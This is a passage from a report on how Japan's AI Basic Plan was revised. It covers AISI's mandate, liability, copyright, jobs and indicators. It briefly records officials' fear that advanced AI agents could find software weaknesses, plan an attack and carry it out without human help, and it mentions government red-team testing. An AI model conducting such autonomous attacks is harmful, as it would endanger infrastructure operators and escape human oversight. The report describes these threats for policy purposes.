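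The plan's other international measures are more technical. Japan is to help write AI standards on the joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Japan also wants AI models from different developers to work together, which would help it become the meeting point for AI that the plan describes.

The September draft promised that Japan would take an active part in "balanced" discussions of military AI that weigh humanitarian concerns against security. This wording is almost unchanged in the final plan, and no version says which weapons or uses Japan would oppose. On 19 December the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, was more specific about Japan's own plans. He told the Headquarters that the armed forces were concentrating on AI for command and control and for unmanned equipment.

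The policy towards the Global South changed more. Under the September text, the government would develop a model of cooperation through the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, an international research body based in Jakarta. The November outline no longer mentions the institute, which was the only organisation the September text had named to do the work. Instead, Japan and its partners would create a model together, so that varied AI systems can develop independently in each region. This gives partner countries a more equal role. Six ministries and agencies, led by the foreign ministry, share responsibility.

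### Deciding what AISI is for

The panel's working group on the plan discussed AISI on 18 February, 5 March and 30 March 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Towards the Revision of the AI Basic Plan* (2026) records that members repeatedly raised its limited resources. One hoped that AISI would ease the public's fears about AI. Another objected that the government should describe the risks accurately and let people judge for themselves. Some suggested that the Cabinet Office take over public outreach if AISI could not manage it. Members also worried about losing trained staff to better-paying companies.

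The group's members were also unsure about AISI's role in national security. One thought it debatable whether AISI should deal with the subject and saw its proper role as technical support. The group's interim summary nevertheless made preventing threats to national security one of AISI's three purposes, alongside spreading trustworthy products and making Japanese industry more competitive through international standards.

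According to the summary, AISI is to create standards for measuring AI, develop the ability to evaluate models itself, collect and share information, and lead international cooperation. Evaluating models itself would do the most to make it resemble the UK institute. With partners such as the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), AISI would build a proper testing environment and use it on new products from companies that had signed cooperation agreements. It would begin with language models and later test AI agents and physical AI.

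The summary also gives AISI a larger role in the governance cycle. The institute would provide technical help with Article 16 investigations into deepfakes, intellectual property violations, and discrimination in schools or hiring. It could also give the authorities technical information to help keep high-risk products off the market. It would use Japan's security clearance system to handle sensitive information. The government would also consider making the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of AISI and finding stable funding for the institute.

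### The second plan and frontier AI

By June 2026, the government's main worry had shifted towards cyberattacks. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, citing Jiji Press, reports that the second plan was drafted with advanced models in mind, such as Claude Mythos from the American company Anthropic. Officials feared that AI agents could find unknown weaknesses in software, plan an attack and carry it out without human help.

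In response, the second plan sets out a programme called Project YATA-Shield. The government will use the most capable AI models to search its own critical systems for weaknesses. It will also warn operators of critical infrastructure and introduce measures first in fields such as finance and then in others. AISI will collect information on the hacking abilities of AI models and evaluate them. The programme is much more concrete than the first plan's promise of appropriate measures, but it makes Japan's defence depend partly on access to advanced models, many of them foreign.

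Beyond cyberattacks, the government promises to speed up Article 16 investigations and set rules for public bodies that use AI agents. It also plans to give people harmed by AI better access to advice and help companies set up ways to handle complaints. The Headquarters will collect incident reports and use them to prompt ministries to review their rules. The plan also calls for a system to feed AISI's evaluations into those rules, a link the first plan left vague.

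When the Headquarters approved the draft on 10 July, Takaichi promised to review the AI Promotion Act and related systems, and to strengthen AISI, so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's account of the meeting, she treated this as a goal not yet reached. A larger staff would not be enough, because AISI also needs developers to let it test their models. The working group proposed securing that access through cooperation agreements, but the Act does not penalise developers that refuse to sign one.

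In the second plan, the government says it has strengthened AISI and promises to recruit more technical experts. However, the plan's governance chapter gives no current headcount, so it does not show whether the staff had doubled. The chapter also does not mention Takaichi's goal of 200 people or the British benchmark.

AISI continued to cooperate with other institutes in the autumn. It held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart on 8 and 9 October, and about 30 people took part, according to Kanehiro Akinai's *Japanese and Korean AI Safety Bodies Hold First Joint Technical Meeting* (2026). The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on red teaming with several kinds of data.

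Japan is also building some testing capacity outside AISI. On 14 October, NICT and the companies Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet announced a platform that will repeatedly test generative AI with borderline questions. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Platform to Keep Checking Generative AI with "Borderline Questions"* (2026) reports that the three organizations hope to have it running in the next fiscal year.

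Britain's experience suggests that even a large institute's access to models can be insecure. In October 2026, after reports that the White House had restricted British access to the latest American models, the UK's AI minister said the country would keep its early access for safety tests, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

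## Jobs, liability, copyright and the yearly revision of the plan

Under the fourth policy, "collaborating with AI", the government is to prepare society for AI that most people use every day. Many of its measures are promises to study a question before deciding anything, such as which jobs AI will take over or who should pay when it causes damage. The yearly revision of the plan matters here because it gives the government a regular chance to turn finished studies into decisions.

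### Companies, jobs and retraining

The November outline calls for companies to reorganise around AI, which officials call "AI transformation" or AX. This means changing products, working methods and company culture to suit what AI can do, not just giving staff a chatbot. The economy ministry was to make companies' progress visible and concentrate its support on those moving ahead. The second plan keeps the task of making progress visible but replaces the concentrated support with training and recruiting staff, and it explicitly includes small and mid-sized firms. AX also grew from one measure among many into the theme of the second plan, whose subtitle begins "Japan AI Transformation".

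The early-December draft added a study of an "AI economic sphere" in which AI agents trade with one another. For example, a household's agent might buy electricity from a power company's agent without a person approving each deal. The Cabinet Office is to follow how this economy develops and work out what it should look like. The measure is almost unchanged in the final plan and the second plan, and no version sets a date for the results. In June 2026, Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY gave the expert panel the example of a family moving house, where agents acting for the family, companies and public offices could make the arrangements together. He doubted this would happen by itself, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Sixth Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2026).

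The government promises to study two effects of AI on employment: "substitution", where AI does work people used to do, and "complementarity", where it makes workers more productive. Many jobs will probably see some of each. Panel members disagreed about which to stress. In December 2025 Mori wanted the government to emphasise complementarity and dispel the fear that AI takes people's jobs. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group told the June meeting that AI would keep replacing people and that the government should design its systems on that assumption, though he expected Japan's labour shortage to soften the effect.

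The government had little Japanese evidence to settle this, because the main study was slow to start. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Strategy Panel Presents Draft Vision of "AX" in 2030* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office and the labour ministry planned it for the second half of fiscal 2026, which began in October. They plan to survey companies and workers, estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and analyse the effects on jobs and wages.

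The plan provides for retraining without waiting for the study. One aim is to create "advanced essential workers", people in essential jobs who use AI and other digital technology to earn more than they do now. The plan also covers AI skills for employees, a revised national standard for digital skills, and AI literacy in schools. The second plan sorts AI talent into five groups, from citizens who can use AI properly to specialist researchers. Officials expect the greatest demand for "implementation" staff, who understand both AI and a particular workplace. The Japan Association of New Economy agreed that a lack of such people was the main obstacle to AX, and argued in its June 2026 comments that they need training on real projects. The panel's working group on talent warned against defining the required skills too rigidly, because AI that writes code had already changed the demand for software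 engineers.

### "Human capabilities"

The outline used the phrase "human capabilities" (*ningenryoku*) without defining it. In early December the drafters listed creativity, thinking, judgement, adaptability and communication as examples. The New Economy association still found the term vague in 2026 and proposed replacing it with "various human abilities".

By then a working group had made the idea more specific. According to the Cabinet Office's *Towards the Revision of the AI Basic Plan*, the core is "human agency", which has five elements:

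1. The ability to set one's own questions and goals.
2. Judgement and critical thinking.
3. Accountability for decisions.
4. Non-cognitive skills, such as empathy and perseverance.
5. A sense of one's own worth.

The group worried about "AI shallow thinking", in which people read a complete and plausible answer from AI, feel that they have thought enough, and pass it on. It feared that children who grow up with this habit might never develop much judgement. One member said that teenagers use AI more skilfully than any other generation, often as a partner or even a lover, and are also the most afraid of it. The group called for research on these effects and for time spent learning offline.

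The second plan adopts human agency and offline learning. It also calls for a review of the 2019 "human-centred AI society" principles, on which the first plan is based. These changes give schools a clearer direction, but the plan includes no way to measure whether anyone's human capabilities have improved.

### Who pays when AI causes damage

The November outline includes only a promise to consider "civil liability and the like". The December versions define the question as who is liable, and for how much, when the use of AI leads to an accident or damage. For example, if a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, the doctor, the hospital, the software company and the developer of the underlying model may all have contributed. The economy ministry was to lead the work on liability.

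The ministry produced a guide to civil liability in April 2026. It sorts AI systems by function and suggests how to divide responsibility for each type. The New Economy association said the guide drew on too few cases to help companies designing new services. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka told the panel in June that it also postponed a full treatment of AI agents. He thought the uncertainty was already keeping Japanese companies from using agents.

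The association wanted companies that follow official guidelines to face less liability, arguing that companies otherwise have no incentive to comply with voluntary rules. This would give the guidelines more force, but it could also leave injured people to bear part of the cost unless insurance or a public fund covered it.

The second plan moves the lead to the Cabinet Office and widens the question from civil liability to responsibility in general, with AI agents in mind. A footnote describes three roles for people:

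| Term | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Takes part directly while AI carries out a task |
| Human on the loop | Designs and monitors the process, and leaves the task to AI |
| Human in the lead | Controls AI as a tool and keeps the initiative in decisions |

Miho Naganuma of NEC said that each company currently decides when a person must step in. The working group on human capabilities had seen a risk that a company might put a person in the loop only to have someone to blame. A busy employee who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day has little real control over them.

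Officials were also looking at some of the licensing rules that the plan does not name. The regulatory reform office told the June meeting that it was examining how the Attorneys Act applies to legal AI and how the rules for paid job placement apply to AI that interviews or scouts candidates.

### Copyright and voices

The measure on intellectual property changed in every version:

| Text | Measure |
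|---|---|
| September rough draft | Transparency and the protection of property |
| November outline | Transparency, including guidelines on paying content holders |
| Early-December draft | The same, but for "intellectual property" |
| Final plan | Transparency; promoting payment to content holders; advice services and plain information; a study of rights in AI-made products |
| Second plan | The same, with new measures on the unauthorised use of voices |

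"Content holders" are the owners of works such as books, music and pictures, which developers use to train AI. They wanted payment, which depends on transparency because they first need to know whether a developer used their work.

The word "guidelines" disappeared between 5 and 19 December. According to the minutes of the panel's December meeting, the lawyer Atsushi Okada said the draft should not lean too far towards payment and should treat payment and transparency as parallel aims. He also wanted to keep the existing Copyright Act. Yosuke Okada, who heads the AI company ABEJA, feared Japan might regulate its own companies more strictly than other countries did. The final plan lists payment as a separate task alongside transparency, much as Atsushi Okada had asked.

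The government still pursued written rules, however. At the same December meeting, its intellectual property office said it would begin with guidelines and try to win public understanding. By June 2026 it was working on a "principle code" for AI and had put it out for public comment. The code is meant to secure transparency and fair payment. It would be soft law, so if a developer refused to pay for a content holder's work, the holder would still have to rely on existing copyright law.

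The study of AI-made products deals with a separate question, whether anyone owns the rights to a design made with AI. If a company uses AI to design a chair, for example, this may not be clear. The final plan and the second plan both promise to examine the question, but neither indicates an answer.

The second plan is more concrete about voices. In it, the government promises guidelines on when using someone's voice without permission violates their personality rights or their right to control the commercial use of their identity. The government also commits to examining whether to change the law, and names the Unfair Competition Prevention Act as a candidate.

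### The numbers in the press

The yearly revision was already in the outline. The final plan added a promise of benchmarks and monitoring but does not specify the benchmarks.

Two weeks earlier, Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025) had reported figures from a draft that the news agency obtained on 5 December. Under this draft, the government would raise the share of the public using AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, and would seek about 1 trillion yen of private investment for research and development.

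These figures appear in neither the early-December draft, which the panel discussed on the same Friday, nor the text that the Headquarters approved on 19 December. So officials apparently considered these goals, but the Cabinet did not adopt them as part of the plan. The panel's caution about hasty targets is consistent with this, although Naganuma welcomed numerical goals in the plan as progress. Fukuoka suggested comparing Japan later with countries such as Britain, Germany, France and South Korea, because matching the United States or China was unrealistic.

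The 50% goal would have become outdated almost immediately. In February 2026 the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, ran an online survey. *Generative AI Users Surge to 55%, Led by Teenagers* (2026) reports that 55% of people aged ten and over used generative AI, about twice the 26.7% in the government's white paper for 2024. The two surveys may not be comparable, and an online survey misses people who rarely use the internet. The 55% appears to come from a first round with 30,001 people. The Commission's report describes a second round with 1,442 users, divided equally by sex and age group. About 70% of these users used AI at least once a week, and 57% said it had improved their lives. Around 60% worried about false information, and a similar share worried about privacy or losing their ability to think.

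The investment goal is separate from the 1 trillion yen of public money that the government later promised for a foundation model. In June 2026, AI minister Kimi Onoda told the panel that the government expected more than 100 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. That would be roughly 7 trillion yen a year. The projection covers the government's wider growth strategy and includes chip factories, so it cannot show whether investment in AI itself is on course.

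### How the second plan was made

The roadmap that Prime Minister Takaichi ordered in December 2025 was to cover institutional reform, training and data as well as investment targets. Five working groups each met three or four times in February and March 2026, and the panel considered their findings at its fourth meeting on 9 April.

The group on industry did not produce an investment target. One member pointed out that nobody had calculated how much Japan needed to invest, and suggested working backwards from how much productivity would rise if every company used AI as well as the best ones. The group left the figures to the council in charge of the growth strategy.

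The group on institutions had more influence on the text. Its members thought officials could no longer expect to get rules right the first time, and proposed treating some rules as a "perpetual beta", like software that its makers keep improving after release. They wanted more caution where people's lives, bodies or rights were at stake. The second plan adds this approach to the outline's three principles as a fourth, "trial, learning and iteration".

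The public had five days, including a weekend, to comment on the draft, from 19 to 23 June. The New Economy association had asked for about a month. The government still received around 9,000 comments, compared with 603 on the outline the previous November. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of them, and warned that mass comments of this kind defeat the purpose of a consultation. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to public opinion. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo noted that the comments included concerns about human rights and the environment, and asked the government to show clearly that it was willing to talk with citizens.

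The panel discussed the results on 26 June, three days after the consultation closed, and left the final wording to its chair. The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July. Fukuoka asked for a session on progress before the next revision, because the plan now contained so many measures that they needed monitoring.

### Preparing the third plan

The government soon began work on the next version. In April the governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had proposed a new national goal of turning Japan into an "AI-driven state" that redesigns its institutions around AI. On 1 October Takaichi told Toshiharu Furukawa, by then the minister for AI strategy, to prepare three documents with two other ministers by the end of the year: a concrete picture of a society that has gone through AX, principles for regulatory reform, and an action plan.

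The panel discussed the picture on 26 October, when officials presented examples of life in 2030, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. Public offices would use linked data to find people who need support and provide it before they apply. In a disaster, AI would detect damage early and start the response without waiting for emergency calls. Early support could help people who do not know what they are entitled to, but the state would have to combine a lot of information about them.

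Officials also presented figures on AI use by sector, from a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers:

| Sector | Workers whose employer uses or is testing generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
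| Health care, nursing care and welfare | 8.9% |

The figures are lowest in health care, transport and construction, which are short of workers and have been targeted by the plan since 2025. Officials proposed a short-term plan for such sectors by the end of the year. The table also shows that a benchmark depends on its definition. Even the top sector is below the 55.2% of companies that the white paper counted as users in 2024, although the survey includes employers that were only running trials.

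A new working group, which was due to meet for the first time on 28 October, is to consider amending the AI Promotion Act. It is to discuss how the law should deal with serious danger to people's lives from the misuse or unexpected behaviour of advanced AI. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the Act has a review clause that requires the government to take any measures that prove necessary. In June the New Economy association had asked the government to keep relying mainly on guidelines and self-regulation, because companies find it costly to adjust to changing rules.

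Another group planned to start work on the plan's indicators in November. It is to discuss how to measure changes in how organisations work, as well as the rate of adoption, and whether to make public and private investment an indicator. It has until March 2027 to decide on the indicators and the method of monitoring. The government expects to prepare "Basic Plan 3.0" around June, so it will have only about three months of results under the new system when it rewrites the plan.
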